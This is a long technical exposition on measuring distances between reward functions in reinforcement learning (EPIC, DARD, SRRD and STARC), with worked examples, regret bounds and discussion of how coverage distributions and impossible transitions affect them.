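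The theorem describes L as the Lipschitz constant of R1 and R2, but the proof applies the smoothness assumption to the standardised rewards, and L must be their Lipschitz constant. Otherwise, the bound would fail under a change of units. Multiplying both rewards by a small number c multiplies the regret by c, but it would multiply the second term by c², because ‖R1‖₂ and L would each scale by c. For small enough c, the second term, which penalises poor coverage, would become negligible relative to the regret.

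Unlike the bound for finite environments, this one doesn't go to zero with D, because its second term doesn't contain D. Gleave and colleagues prove separately that regret itself goes to zero along a sequence of rewards whose D goes to zero, if the space of transitions is bounded (in a technical sense), the coverage density stays above some positive number everywhere, and the policies' distributions have no probability concentrated at single points. This holds because a smooth function with a large value at one point also has large values in a small ball around it. The ball has at least some minimum probability under the coverage distribution, so the average difference can't be close to zero while a large difference remains anywhere in the covered space. The proof requires a single smoothness constant that holds for all the rewards in the sequence. It establishes only the limit, and gives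 no convenient figure for how small D must be to keep regret below a given level.

### How small the distance has to be

If no reward under R1 is larger than r in absolute value, every return lies between −r/(1 − γ) and r/(1 − γ), so regret can't exceed 2r/(1 − γ) whatever R2 is. The theorem's finite bound is therefore informative only if it is below 2r/(1 − γ). This calculation is not in the original paper.

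When ‖R1‖₂ equals r, as it does for a reward that is +1 or −1 on every transition, the theorem's bound is 16KrD/(1 − γ). The factors r and 1/(1 − γ) cancel in the comparison, leaving D < 1/(8K).

| K | Example with uniform coverage | D must be below | Correlation must be above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none in practice | 0.125 | 0.97 |
| 8 | 2 states, 2 actions | 0.016 | 0.9995 |
| 400 | 10 states, 4 actions | 0.0003 | 0.9999998 |
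| 4,096 | 32 states, 4 actions | 0.00003 | 0.999999998 |

The values of K in the last three rows are realistic. In a deterministic environment with a fixed starting state, a deterministic policy makes its first transition with probability 1. If uniform coverage gives each of 400 transitions a probability of 1/400, K has to be 400.

The case K = 1 is of no practical interest. It requires every transition to have the same probability under both optimal policies as under the coverage distribution, at every time step. Both policies then have the same occupancy measure and the same return, so the theorem isn't needed to show that the regret is zero.

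With the sharper constant of 5.7, the threshold for K = 400 rises from 0.0003 to about 0.0009. A sparse reward helps more, because it has a small root mean square. If R1 is 1 on one of the 400 transitions and 0 on the rest, ‖R1‖₂ is 0.05. No return is negative in this case, so regret can't exceed 1/(1 − γ). The theorem gives a tighter bound than this once D is below 0.003, even with the original constant.

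The bound has the same weakness for reward x, in an environment where every number is easy to check. The learned reward that wrongly gives 0.5 for action b has distance 0.26 from x. With uniform coverage and K = 8, the bound on regret is about 116. But an agent has to return to s1 before it can receive the reward in x again, which limits it to every second step, so no policy in any environment can have regret above about 5.3.

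Distances of 0.0003 are also hard to measure from samples. In the more careful of two EPIC runs on PointMass, Gleave and colleagues used 32,768 samples for each of the two batches and repeated the estimate with 30 random seeds. The 95 per cent confidence intervals still averaged 0.0023 in width, more than seven times the threshold for K = 400.

Learned rewards can work well at much larger distances. In the maze task, Gleave and colleagues fitted a reward directly to labelled rewards. Its estimated distance from the true reward was 0.036, with random exploration as the coverage distribution. Agents trained on it had an average true return of −5.47, close to that of agents trained on the true reward. The Mirage reward had a distance of only 0.017 under the same coverage distribution, but agents trained on it did badly.

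## Which transitions the distance is measured on

The coverage distribution determines which errors the EPIC distance can detect and, through the coverage constant K, how strong the regret bound is. The bound weakens when an optimal policy often makes transitions that are rare under the coverage distribution.

### How coverage sets the constant

Gleave and colleagues define K one time step at a time, which is stricter than their proof requires. The proof adds up discounted reward differences, so K only needs to compare a policy's share of discounted visits to each transition with that transition's coverage probability. In the earlier deterministic example with 400 transitions (10 states and 4 actions), uniform coverage gave a K of 400 under the step-by-step definition. If γ is 0.99 and the policy circles through all ten states, it spends at most about 10 per cent of its discounted visits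 on any one transition, and K falls to about 42. But if the policy reaches a goal in five steps and then stays there, it spends 95 per cent of its discounted visits on a single transition, and K is about 380.

Uniform coverage is the cautious choice, because K can't exceed 400 here whatever the policy or the environment. Expert coverage draws transitions from an expert, a policy that is optimal under R1. If the coverage matches the expert's discounted visits exactly, K is 1 for the expert. But the theorem also requires a K for the policy that is optimal under R2, and no finite K exists if that policy makes transitions the expert never makes, which it may. With half the coverage from the expert and half from the uniform distribution, K is at most 2 for the expert and at most 800 for any other policy. The bound has to use the larger value, so adding expert data doesn't tighten it unless the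 other policy behaves much like the expert.

One fix is to draw half the coverage from the policy trained on R2, but this requires the training run that the distance was meant to replace, and it covers only the environment where the run took place. Another is to keep the policy close to the covered transitions during training. Gleave and colleagues want predictions about unseen environments, so they instead recommend broad coverage over plausible transitions. Leaving out impossible transitions reduces K. In the example, only 40 of the 400 transitions can occur, so uniform coverage of those 40 gives a K of at most 40. However, the guarantee no longer holds in any new environment where one of the other 360 becomes possible.

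Thin coverage can hide a large error. Suppose a learned reward is correct except on one transition, where it is too high by ten times the root mean square of the canonical true reward. If that transition has a coverage probability of one in a million, the EPIC distance is only about 0.005 (ignoring the small changes that canonicalisation makes elsewhere). Judged by the distance alone, the two rewards look almost identical, but an agent that can repeat the transition will probably learn to do so. The theorem still holds, because K is then close to a million and the bound is far above any possible loss. An estimate from 32,768 samples has a 97 per cent chance of missing the transition, in which case it would be zero.

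### Four learned rewards in a maze

In 2020, Gleave and colleagues tested how much the choice of coverage matters for learned rewards. They learned four rewards for PointMaze, the maze task also used for Mirage. They fitted one by regression on labelled transitions and another to preferences between short trajectories. The other two came from adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, which trains a reward model to tell expert demonstrations from the behaviour of a generator, a second policy that learns at the same time. One of these two rewards depends only on the state, and the other depends on both the state and the action. All the training data came from a program with access to the true reward, so it contained no human error.

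"Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions" measured each reward's EPIC distance from the true reward under three coverage distributions. One came from a policy that takes random actions, one from an expert trained on the true reward, and one from a mixture that switches between the two policies with a probability of 5 per cent at each step. The paper then trained new agents on each reward, with nine random seeds, in the original maze and in a test maze with the wall in a different place. A policy trained for the original maze runs into the wall in the test maze.

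| Reward | Distance, random coverage | Distance, expert coverage | Distance, mixture | True return, training maze | True return, test maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.00006 | 0.00005 | 0.00004 | −5.19 | −6.59 |
| Regression | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 | −5.47 | −6.30 |
| Preferences | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.57 | −5.04 |
| Adversarial, state only | 0.572 | 0.520 | 0.404 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
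| Adversarial, state and action | 0.776 | 0.930 | 0.894 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
| Mirage | 0.017 | 0.00005 | 0.397 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

The choice of coverage made little difference to the distances of the four learned rewards. None changed by as much as a factor of two, and the ranking was the same in every column. The two rewards with small distances led to good policies in both mazes and the two with large distances led to bad ones, even though the distances were computed only in the original maze.

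This is encouraging, but the test is coarse. Every distance is either at most 0.1 or above 0.4, so the experiment doesn't show where between those values policies start to fail. The returns also depend on how well training went. In the test maze, agents trained on the preference reward did better under the true reward than agents trained on the true reward, and the 95 per cent confidence intervals don't overlap. No policy can do better under the true reward than one that is optimal for it, so the agents trained on the true reward must have been suboptimal. The theorem is about optimal policies, so it doesn't strictly apply to these agents.

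The adversarial rewards also illustrate the coverage problem. Their generators did well in the original maze, with returns of −5.43 and −5.05, close to those of agents trained on the true reward, so the generators' behaviour gave no sign that the rewards were flawed. Only agents trained from scratch on the finished rewards did badly. Gleave and colleagues suggest that these rewards are reasonable on the transitions the generator makes but not on those a new agent makes while it learns.

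### The Mirage reward

Gleave and colleagues wrote the Mirage reward by hand to defeat all the distances they were testing. The reward is wrong only near one state, the mirage, which is far from the agent's starting point and on the other side of the wall, so random exploration rarely gets there. The expert gets there even less often, because it isn't near the best path to the goal.

Random coverage made Mirage look better than the regression reward, and expert coverage was even more misleading. It gave Mirage a distance of 0.00005, the same as the estimate for the true reward compared with itself.

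The random-coverage estimate had a wide 95 per cent confidence interval, from 0.0035 to 0.035, which was a warning that it might be unreliable. The interval was about as wide as one would expect if only a few samples came close to the mirage and dominated the result. For the learned rewards, by contrast, the ends of the EPIC intervals were all within 1 per cent of the mean. Expert coverage gave no such warning, because the upper end of its interval was still below 0.0001. A narrow interval shows that repeated samples from the same distribution give similar results, which also happens when they all miss the error.

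The mixture revealed the problem because the expert policy often carried the agent around the wall, and the random actions then took it off the path to the goal. Under this coverage, Mirage had a distance of 0.397, close to the 0.404 of the state-only adversarial reward, and agents trained on those two rewards did about equally badly. But the mixture worked because of where this mirage was. It would have missed a mirage in a spot that neither policy approaches, even when they alternate. Gleave and colleagues acknowledge that any black-box test of a reward, including training a policy on it, can detect errors only on transitions that occur during the test.

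They also tried four deliberately bad coverage distributions. One of them, Jail, confined random movement to a small square that excludes the goal. Under Jail, the regression reward's distance rose from 0.036 to 0.705, while Mirage's was 0.00003. Another used a policy that heads for the corner opposite the goal. The other two drew states and next states independently, so most of the transitions were impossible jumps. They report that only one of the four changed EPIC's ranking of the learned rewards, but their figures show changes in two, since the adversarial rewards also swap places under the policy that heads for the corner.

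### Rewards for impossible moves

Narrow coverage can miss errors, but Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022) argued in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* that covering every transition creates a different problem. A learned reward is only reliable on transitions similar to its training data. Their example is a home robot that teleports across a room. No robot has produced data like that, so a learned reward is likely to give the jump an arbitrary value. If the comparison includes such values, they can outweigh the differences that matter.

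Even if the coverage distribution includes only possible transitions, impossible ones still affect the EPIC distance, because EPIC's canonicalisation averages over them too. Nyanhongo and colleagues give the example of a ten-by-ten grid, where an agent with four single-step moves can make fewer than 400 of the 40,000 combinations of state, action and next state. About 99 per cent of the values in EPIC's averages would then come from impossible transitions.

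Experiments by Gleave and colleagues had already supported this concern. When they took states and next states from random exploration but paired them independently, the distance of the regression reward rose from 0.036 to 0.128. When they drew every component of the states from a normal distribution, it rose to 0.398. The reward function was supposed to be the same one that led to good policies, and only the transitions in the comparison had changed. A threshold for an acceptable distance is therefore meaningful only for a specific coverage distribution.

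The objection doesn't apply to every use of EPIC. Wulfe and colleagues grant that evaluating impossible transitions makes the distance robust to arbitrary changes in the environment, and that one could justifiably call two rewards different if they disagree only on such transitions. Evaluating these transitions is a strength for hand-written rewards, which have an intended value everywhere, but it makes the distance between learned rewards depend on values that no data support.

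### Staying close to the real dynamics

Wulfe and colleagues propose the Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD), which uses a model of the environment's transition function. Its transformation looks almost the same as EPIC's:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S″) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S′, A, S″)].

EPIC draws the random states S′ and S″ from one distribution for the whole state space. In DARD, S′ is a state that the model predicts after s under a random action A, and S″ is a state that it predicts after s′, so both are within a step or two of the transition in question. DARD then computes the distance from the correlation between the two transformed rewards, as EPIC does.

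Shaping still cancels. If we add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward, the average over moves from s′ contributes γ²E[Φ(S″)] − γΦ(s′), the average over moves from s contributes Φ(s) − γE[Φ(S′)], and the last term contributes γE[Φ(S′)] − γ²E[Φ(S″)]. These three contributions and the added shaping term sum to zero.

Wulfe and colleagues tested DARD in two physics simulations, one of several agents navigating around each other and one of a robot arm. They report that DARD predicted the performance of policies trained on learned rewards significantly better than the baseline distances did, and that reward values for impossible transitions could make EPIC ineffective. Because DARD needs a transition model, which may be learned, it lacks EPIC's main attraction, a single comparison that covers every environment. Wulfe and colleagues recommend DARD where the physics is unlikely to change between training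 and deployment.

The problem is in the last term, where S′ follows s and S″ follows s′, but nothing ensures that S″ can follow S′. Wulfe and colleagues admit that the transitions from S′ to S″ don't quite match the real dynamics, but argue that they are much closer to possible transitions than EPIC's are. They also found that learned rewards were fairly insensitive to the small errors that result. Nyanhongo and colleagues see the mismatch as a source of error when data are sparse.

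Skalse and colleagues add that DARD has no regret bound. They also point out that it removes only potential shaping, not S′-redistribution. The DARD distance can therefore still depend on the rewards of impossible transitions, which affect no policy's return.

An invented environment with three states shows how serious this problem can be. The agent begins in a state called Start, where action a leads to Left and action b leads to Right. It then stays in that state whatever action it takes. Let γ be 0.9, and let the random action A be a or b with equal probability. The true reward R1 is 9 for moving from Start to Left and 0 for every other transition. The learned reward R2 is 9 for moving from Start to Right and 0 for moving from Start to Left, so it ranks all policies in the opposite order. R2 also gives −20 for moving from Right to Left and +20 for moving from Left to Right, although the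 agent can never make either move.

For the move from Start to Left, S′ is Left or Right with equal probability, and S″ is always Left. The transformed value is 9 − 4.5 = 4.5 under R1 and 0 − 4.5 − 0.9 × ½ × (−20) = 4.5 under R2. For the move from Start to Right, both rewards have a transformed value of −4.5, and for staying in Left or Right both values are 0. The transformed rewards are identical on every possible transition, so the DARD distance is 0 if the coverage distribution includes exactly those transitions. Yet an agent that optimises R2 goes to Right and gets 0 under R1 when it could have had 9, which is a relative regret of 1.

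The example also shows why the proof of EPIC's regret bound doesn't carry over to DARD. That proof assumes that canonicalisation adds only potential shaping. DARD's last term depends on s and s′ jointly, and in general no potential can reproduce it. The transformation can therefore reverse the policy ordering, as it does for R2 here. The values of 20 are artificial, but Wulfe and colleagues started from the observation that learned rewards can have arbitrary values on impossible transitions.

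### When most of the transitions are missing

Wulfe and colleagues assume that a learned reward has a value for every transition, even if some values are unreliable, but a log of an agent's behaviour contains rewards only for the transitions that occurred. Nyanhongo and colleagues call this problem transition sparsity. It can result from having few recordings or from restrictions on how the agent can move, which more recording cannot overcome.

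The usual sampling method for EPIC estimates the average reward for leaving a state by adding up rewards and dividing by the number of samples. If half the transitions out of s are missing from the log, the sum has half its terms but the divisor stays the same, so the estimate removes only about half of the shaping term −Φ(s).

Nyanhongo and colleagues measured this in an example with eight states, one action and γ = 0.5. The reward was 1 everywhere, plus random shaping with potentials of up to 20 in size. Since a constant reward has a canonical value of 0, every shaped version should also give 0. Over 1,000 simulations, the standard deviation of EPIC's estimate for one transition was 0 with a complete sample and 2.84 with about a third of the transitions missing. With about 77 per cent missing, it was 7.36, several times the size of the original reward.

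Their alternative is the Sparsity Resilient Reward Distance (SRRD). It takes its averages over groups of states that actually follow one another in the data. For a transition (s, a, s′), S1 contains the states that follow s′, and S2 the non-terminal states that follow s. S3 contains every state from which a sampled transition starts, and S4 the states that follow those in S3. S5 follows S1, and S6 follows S2. The canonical form is

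C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S1) − R(s, A, S2) − γR(S3, A, S4) + γ²R(S1, A, S5) − γR(S2, A, S6) + γR(S3, A, S6) − γ²R(S4, A, S5)].

This formula starts from the same reasoning as EPIC and DARD. The original reward and the first three averages remove the shaping at s and s′ but leave potentials for S1, S2, S3 and S4. Each of the four remaining averages starts from one of these groups and cancels its potential. These averages introduce new potentials for S5 and S6, but each appears twice with opposite signs, so they cancel.

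Six of the eight terms use transitions in the order the agent made them, so the log is likely to contain them. The other two, the averages from S3 to S6 and from S4 to S5, pair states from different parts of the data. Some of their values are still usually available, because S3 includes all of S2 and S4 includes all of S1. Unlike DARD's last term, each of these averages depends on only one end of the transition (S6 depends on s, and S5 on s′), so it can act as a potential.

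Nyanhongo and colleagues prove upper bounds on the shaping that remains when data are missing, relative to the size of the rewards. If M is the largest potential and Z the largest unshaped reward, the bound is M/Z for EPIC, 2M/(3Z) for DARD and M/(3Z) for SRRD. The proof limits the leftover shaping to 2M for all three methods. The bounds differ only because the proof then divides by Z times the number of reward terms still in the formula, which is two for EPIC, three for DARD and six for SRRD. A formula with more terms therefore gets a smaller bound even if it leaves just as much shaping behind. They caution that the actual errors may not follow this order.

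Its regret bound has the same form as EPIC's, with a constant twice as large because the canonical form has eight terms instead of four. For policies π1 and π2 that are optimal under R1 and R2,

J1(π1) − J1(π2) ≤ 32K · ‖R1‖₂ · D(R1, R2)/(1 − γ),

where D is now the SRRD distance. The proof assumes that S3 and S4 have the same distribution. This is roughly true of one long recording, but in short episodes S3 includes starting states to which the agent may never return, and S4 includes terminal states. Another step treats all the groups of following states as identical, which fits full coverage better than the sparse data for which SRRD was designed.

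The bound also still contains K. SRRD makes better use of the transitions in a log, but it has no information about rewards outside the log, so it still would not detect a Mirage-like error there.

The experiments provide better evidence that SRRD removes shaping well. Nyanhongo and colleagues took a reward on a 20-by-20 grid and added shaping between one and five times as large as the reward. They then sampled the original and the shaped version separately, with between 1 and 2,000 runs of a random policy. The correct distance between the two is 0. SRRD's average distance over 200 trials approached 0 with the least data, followed by DARD's and then EPIC's. When the agent could move only to adjacent cells, coverage stayed below 10 per cent however many runs they added. EPIC then did barely better than a plain correlation between the raw rewards, while SRRD clearly did better than the rest.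 The same patterns appeared in a task where a ball must avoid moving obstacles.

The advantage holds only when the rewards differ mainly by shaping. When Nyanhongo and colleagues added random noise of up to five times the largest shaped reward, all three distances performed about as badly as the plain correlation.

Another experiment used the distances to identify agents. A program guessed which agent a reward function belonged to by finding the most similar rewards among labelled examples. The tests covered seven domains, including the game StarCraft II, robot manipulation and hospital records, with four kinds of reward in each. SRRD had the highest accuracy in 23 of the 28 combinations. Its lead over EPIC was sometimes large, as in a simulated drone battle with one kind of learned reward, where SRRD reached 78.3 per cent and EPIC 63.7. The lead was smaller on the hospital records with hand-specified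 rewards, where SRRD reached 59.2 per cent and EPIC 56.5. DARD beat EPIC in only 12 of the 28 combinations, so its use of the dynamics brought no consistent benefit here.

Better accuracy takes more computation. With two batches of 32,768 samples, as in Gleave and colleagues' more careful runs, EPIC needs on the order of a billion reward evaluations. DARD and SRRD would need tens of thousands of times as many, by Nyanhongo and colleagues' complexity estimates, so in practice they have to use smaller batches. Neither the shaping tests nor the classification tests measured regret, and recognising which agent a reward belongs to is a different task from predicting what happens when a new agent optimises it.

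## Small distance with the worst possible relative regret

Skalse and colleagues prove two theorems about EPIC that seem to contradict each other. The first is the extension of the regret bound mentioned earlier. One constant U works for all rewards and all environments, so that whenever J2(π2) ≥ J2(π1),

J1(π1) − J1(π2) ≤ U · ‖R1‖₂ · D(R1, R2).

The second theorem is that EPIC isn't sound. No constant U satisfies

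J1(π1) − J1(π2) ≤ U · (max J1 − min J1) · D(R1, R2)

for all pairs of rewards. This is true of every environment taken on its own, so choosing a different constant for each environment doesn't help.

The two inequalities differ in a single factor. The first compares the loss with the size of R1, which depends only on the reward function. The second compares it with the range of returns, which also depends on what the agent can do in the environment. If all policies earn nearly the same return, this range is small even when R1 is large, so a small absolute loss can be as large as the whole range.

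Both theorems apply to a family of distances that Skalse and colleagues call EPIC-like. Each one applies a linear canonicalisation that removes only potential shaping, divides by some norm, and measures the remaining difference. Replacing the correlation with another measure of this kind therefore doesn't make the distance sound.

### One pair of rewards in two environments

The earlier example with two states and two actions shows the problem. Its reward x gives 1 only for taking a in s1 and landing in s2. Let r be a second reward that gives +1 for taking a in s1 and staying there, −1 for taking b in s1 and staying there, and 0 otherwise. Let R1 = x + 0.01r and R2 = x − 0.01r.

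| Transition | R1 | R2 |
|---|---|---|
| s1, a, s1 | 0.01 | −0.01 |
| s1, a, s2 | 1 | 1 |
| s1, b, s1 | −0.01 | 0.01 |
| s1, b, s2 | 0 | 0 |
| any transition from s2 | 0 | 0 |

γ is again 0.9 and all the distributions in EPIC are uniform. The rewards in r average to zero in each state, so canonicalisation leaves r unchanged. The canonical version of x has the same value, −0.1375, on the two transitions where r is nonzero, so its correlation with r is zero. The canonical versions of R1 and R2 therefore share a component of length 0.28 and have opposite components of length 0.005 at right angles to it. The EPIC distance is the sine of half the angle between the two canonical rewards, about 0.018, and their correlation is 0.9994.

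In environment E, every action leads to s1, and the agent starts in s1 or s2 with equal probability. It can never move from s1 to s2, so it never earns the reward of 1, and its return depends only on which action it takes in s1. Under R1, always taking a earns 0.01 per step in s1. This gives a return of 0.1 from s1 and 0.09 from s2, or 0.095 on average. Always taking b returns −0.095. Under R2 the two returns are swapped, so the optimal policy is always to take b. Every policy's return under R1 lies between −0.095 and 0.095, so this policy's regret under R1 is 0.19, the largest possible, and its relative regret is 1.

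Environment F has the same starting distribution, but taking a in s1 now leads to s2, taking b in s1 keeps the agent there, and both actions in s2 lead back to s1. Let p be the discounted number of times a policy moves from s1 to s2. Working out the visits to each state gives

J1 = 1.019p − 0.095 and J2 = 0.981p + 0.095.

Both returns increase with p, so R1 and R2 rank all policies identically. The best policy under either reward always takes a in s1, and its return is 5. Regret is zero even under the wider definition.

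A distance that doesn't use the transition function must give the same value in both environments. The STARC distances do use it, and they are 1 in E and 0 in F. EPIC's value of 0.018 is reasonable for F, though slightly too high, but it is far too low to reflect the relative regret in E.

The EPIC distance between R1 and R2 is close to 0, even though they order the policies in E oppositely. EPIC can also place rewards with identical policy orderings almost as far apart as possible. Changing the sign of R2 gives −x + 0.01r, which has the same return as R1 for every policy in E, but its EPIC distance from R1 is 0.9998. More generally, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* states that, starting from any reward, S′-redistribution alone can produce two rewards whose EPIC distance is arbitrarily close to 1.

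If the coverage distribution is uniform over only the four transitions that can occur in E, the distance between R1 and R2 rises from 0.018 to 0.056. It stays small because the canonicalisation still averages over the impossible move.

### Why the absolute bound still holds

R1 and R2 differ by at most 0.02 on any transition, so the bound for raw differences limits regret to 2 × 0.02 × 10 = 0.4 in every environment. Regret nearly reaches this limit in an environment where the agent starts in s1, b keeps it there, a moves it to s2 with a probability of 1.99 per cent, and s2 always leads back to s1. Under R2, b is better than a by a very small margin, so the optimal policy always takes b, and its regret is 0.39.

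EPIC's own bound, from Gleave and colleagues, is much looser. With uniform coverage, K is at most 8 and ‖R1‖₂ is 0.354, so the bound comes to about 8.1. It holds in E, where the regret is 0.19, but it is useless for relative regret because it is 43 times the range.

Making the two rewards even more similar doesn't lower the relative regret. The table shows the results when the coefficient on r is 0.1, 0.001 or 0.0001 instead of 0.01.

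| Coefficient on r | EPIC distance | Regret in E | Relative regret in E | Upper limit on regret in any environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.18 | 1.9 | 1 | 4 |
| 0.01 | 0.018 | 0.19 | 1 | 0.4 |
| 0.001 | 0.0018 | 0.019 | 1 | 0.04 |
| 0.0001 | 0.00018 | 0.0019 | 1 | 0.004 |

The absolute loss shrinks in step with the distance, as the first theorem requires. The range of returns in E shrinks just as fast, so the ratio of loss to range stays constant. To turn the absolute bound into a relative one, we would need a constant k such that the canonical length of R1 is never more than k times the range. No such k exists in E, because x has a canonical length of 0.28 and a range of zero.

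Skalse and colleagues' proof for an arbitrary environment works the same way. They take a reward under which some policies do better than others and pair it with its negative, so that relative regret is 1. Shrinking both rewards by the same factor leaves relative regret unchanged. They then add to both a large reward that does not change how policies rank in that environment. Once the rewards are scaled to length 1, this shared part makes up nearly all of each, so the distance between them falls towards zero.

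In E, the shared part is x, which has no effect because the rewarded move is impossible. The proof also works without impossible moves, because S′-redistribution can add large rewards that average to zero over an action's possible outcomes. Every environment with at least two states and two actions allows a shared part of this kind.

The earlier example, where the user's reward and the learned reward differ only on states B and C, has a similar structure. Raising the value of A to 100 in both rewards would reduce the EPIC distance between them, but it would not help the user once A becomes unreachable.

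### A distance for all environments has to jump

Like EPIC, the trivial distance that equals 1 between any two different rewards ignores the environment, but it also bounds relative regret everywhere, which EPIC does not. No continuous distance can do both. Skalse and colleagues don't draw this conclusion, but it follows from their definition of soundness.

Suppose d is such a distance, and let U be its constant for environment E. Relative regret between R1 and R2 is 1 in E, so soundness requires 1 ≤ U · d(R1, R2), which means d(R1, R2) is at least 1/U for every positive coefficient on r. But as the coefficient goes to zero, R1 and R2 both approach x on every transition, so by continuity d(R1, R2) goes to d(x, x), which is zero. This is a contradiction, so no such distance exists. The argument only uses the constant for E, so it also rules out continuous distances whose constants vary between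 environments.

Even x must be at least 1/U away from R1. In E, all policies have the same return under x, so someone looking only at x would accept a move from the best policy under R1 to the worst.

EPIC is also discontinuous, but only at rewards that consist entirely of shaping, which give the agent no reason to prefer any policy in any environment. This is much less troublesome than the discontinuity of a distance that is sound everywhere, which has to jump at ordinary rewards such as x, worth up to 5 in environment F.

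The same thing happens at every reward that depends only on states, such as a reward for reaching a goal. In an environment where actions don't affect the next state, every policy has the same return under such a reward. Adding or subtracting a tiny bonus for one action then gives two rewards that rank policies in opposite orders. Gleave and colleagues use such an environment to argue that no distance can give a lower bound on regret everywhere. They describe regret there as zero for all reward functions, which is correct only if the rewards don't depend on the action, as the 0.19 in E shows. Their conclusion still holds, because two very different goals cause no regret when the agent can't influence which goal it reaches.

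The jump comes from relative regret itself. There is nothing to lose in E when the coefficient on r is zero, but when it is one in a million, an agent that optimises R2 loses all of the tiny amount there is to lose. Any distance that bounds relative regret in E must have this jump, even one computed for E alone. Separate distances for E and F can treat x as worthless in E, as it is there, and as valuable in F. A single distance for both environments has to jump at x even when it is used only in F.

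*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* proves a related result for a STARC distance. Rewards that are close in L2 distance can be far apart in STARC distance, as εR and −εR are when ε is small. According to the paper, this example is not very worrying, because rewards so close to zero are unlikely to arise in practice. But even among rewards of a fixed size, some pairs are close in L2 distance and far apart in STARC distance. R1 and R2 are such a pair in E. Both have a length of about 1, and their L2 distance is only 0.028.

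This makes it hard to learn a reward accurately enough. The paper shows that if the demonstrator's policy depends continuously on the reward, some pairs of rewards with a large STARC distance between them produce almost the same behaviour. Suppose a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator in E chooses a over b with odds of e raised to the difference in value between the two actions. The difference is 0.02 under R1, so the demonstrator chooses a in 50.5 per cent of cases, compared with 49.5 per cent under R2. An observer would need about 40,000 choices for the observed share to lie two standard errors from one half, and a coefficient ten times smaller would require a hundred times as many. With fewer choices, the observer can't confidently say which of two opposite policy orderings is right.

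### Which kind of loss matters

The demonstrator example can also support the opposite view. Someone who chooses a over b 50.5 per cent of the time barely cares which one they get, so calling the wrong choice a total failure seems excessive.

Absolute regret depends on the scale of R1, which is a good reason to report it relative to some reference quantity. EPIC's bound does this, using the size of R1. Skalse and colleagues also argue that the choice of reference quantity matters. If the regret is ε and the range of achievable returns is barely larger than ε, they count the loss as large even when the size of R1 is much greater, because the agent has given up nearly all the return it could have gained.

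That argument is persuasive when the environment in question is the only one that matters. The size of R1 includes rewards for transitions that may never occur there, so a loss can look small compared with a reward the agent could never have received. But relative regret can make a small loss look large, because it doesn't distinguish an environment where the agent loses a lot of reward from one where every option is about equally good.

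Suppose a warehouse robot's true reward is 1 for each parcel delivered and −1,000 for hitting a person. A learned reward has the same collision penalty but gives −1 for each delivery. Because the penalty is so large, the EPIC distance between the two rewards can be very small. But in a warehouse with no people in it, a robot that optimizes the learned reward avoids delivering parcels, so its relative regret is 1, the worst possible value.

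Absolute regret is the better measure when the question is whether the robot will seriously injure someone. Injuries have a meaning outside the environment, so people can decide in advance how large a loss is acceptable. With deliveries equal, a regret of at most 50 means the robot adds no more than 5 percentage points to the probability of an immediate collision. An absolute bound can provide this assurance for every warehouse, including ones nobody has tested, but only if it is tight enough, since a bound of 5,000 would not rule out a collision. An absolute bound also requires an estimate of the size of the true rewards, which are usually unknown when the reward is learned.

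The absolute bound isn't much use for judging whether the robot will do its job. A loss of twenty parcels is tiny compared with a collision, but twenty may be all the parcels there were. Relative regret also makes more sense when the unit of reward has no independent meaning, as is often true of rewards inferred from people's choices.

Small absolute losses can also add up. A regret of 0.19 may be acceptable for one agent, but if a company runs a million copies of the same policy in environments like E, they all make the same mistake and lose 190,000 in total. To compare a bound on one agent's loss with an acceptable total, we have to multiply it by the number of agents. Relative regret stays at 1 however many copies there are. That value shows that the policy makes the worst choice available, but not whether the total loss is large.

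The absolute bound does imply a relative one when the range of returns is large enough compared with ‖R1‖₂. If the range is at least φ times ‖R1‖₂, dividing the first theorem's bound by the range shows that relative regret is at most U · D/φ. For R1, φ is about 14 in F and 0.54 in E. With the sharper constant of 5.7 in place of 16, relative regret is at most 0.57 in F, which is a real but weak guarantee. The bound in E is 15, which guarantees nothing. But checking that φ is large enough requires knowing the range of returns under R1, which depends on the transition function that EPIC was designed not to need.

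## Distances computed for one known environment

EPIC assigns R1 and R2 a small distance because they share a large component, x, that no policy can earn in environment E. A distance that uses the transition function can exclude x. The STARC distances do this by removing S′-redistribution as well as shaping before comparing two rewards.

### Building the distance

STARC is a family of distances. Skalse and colleagues build each of them in three steps and leave some freedom in every step.

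The first step is canonicalisation, a function c that turns each reward R into another reward c(R). The function must be linear, and c(R) may differ from R only by shaping and S′-redistribution, so c(R) ranks policies exactly as R does. Two rewards must also have the same canonical version if and only if they differ only by those two operations. EPIC's canonicalisation fails the last condition because it doesn't remove S′-redistribution. In a 2025 summary of the paper, its lead author, Joar Skalse, suggests that with some effort the theory could probably do without linearity.

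The next step removes the scale by dividing c(R) by its length under a norm n. The result is the standardised reward s(R). If c(R) is zero everywhere, s(R) is zero too.

Finally, a metric m measures how far apart the two standardised rewards are, so d(R1, R2) = m(s(R1), s(R2)). The metric must be admissible, meaning it always lies between two positive multiples of some norm. The L2 distance is admissible, and so is the angle between two rewards if the angle between the zero reward and any nonzero reward is set to 90 degrees.

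Canonicalisation is the only difficult step, but there is a simple formula for it:

c(R)(s, a, s′) = E[R(s, a, S′) − V(s) + γV(S′)].

Here the next state S′ is drawn from the environment's transition function τ, and V(s) is the expected return under R from following a fixed policy from state s. Any policy can be used, as long as it is the same for every reward. Skalse and colleagues call this Value-Adjusted Levelling (VAL).

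Averaging over S′ removes redistribution, which by definition leaves that average unchanged. The terms in V remove shaping. Adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward lowers V(s) by Φ(s), so −V(s) rises by Φ(s) and γV(S′) falls by γΦ(S′), which cancels the shaping. The result is the advantage of action a, which is the gain from taking a once and then following the fixed policy, compared with following that policy from the start.

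The formula contains τ, but one can estimate its value without knowing τ explicitly. One runs the fixed policy in the environment and trains a neural network to predict V from the resulting rewards and states. For a given state and action, one then samples next states and averages R(s, a, S′) − V(s) + γV(S′). One can also estimate the norm and the final distance from random samples of transitions. If the environment is small enough to store in a table, one can compute everything exactly in time polynomial in the number of states and actions.

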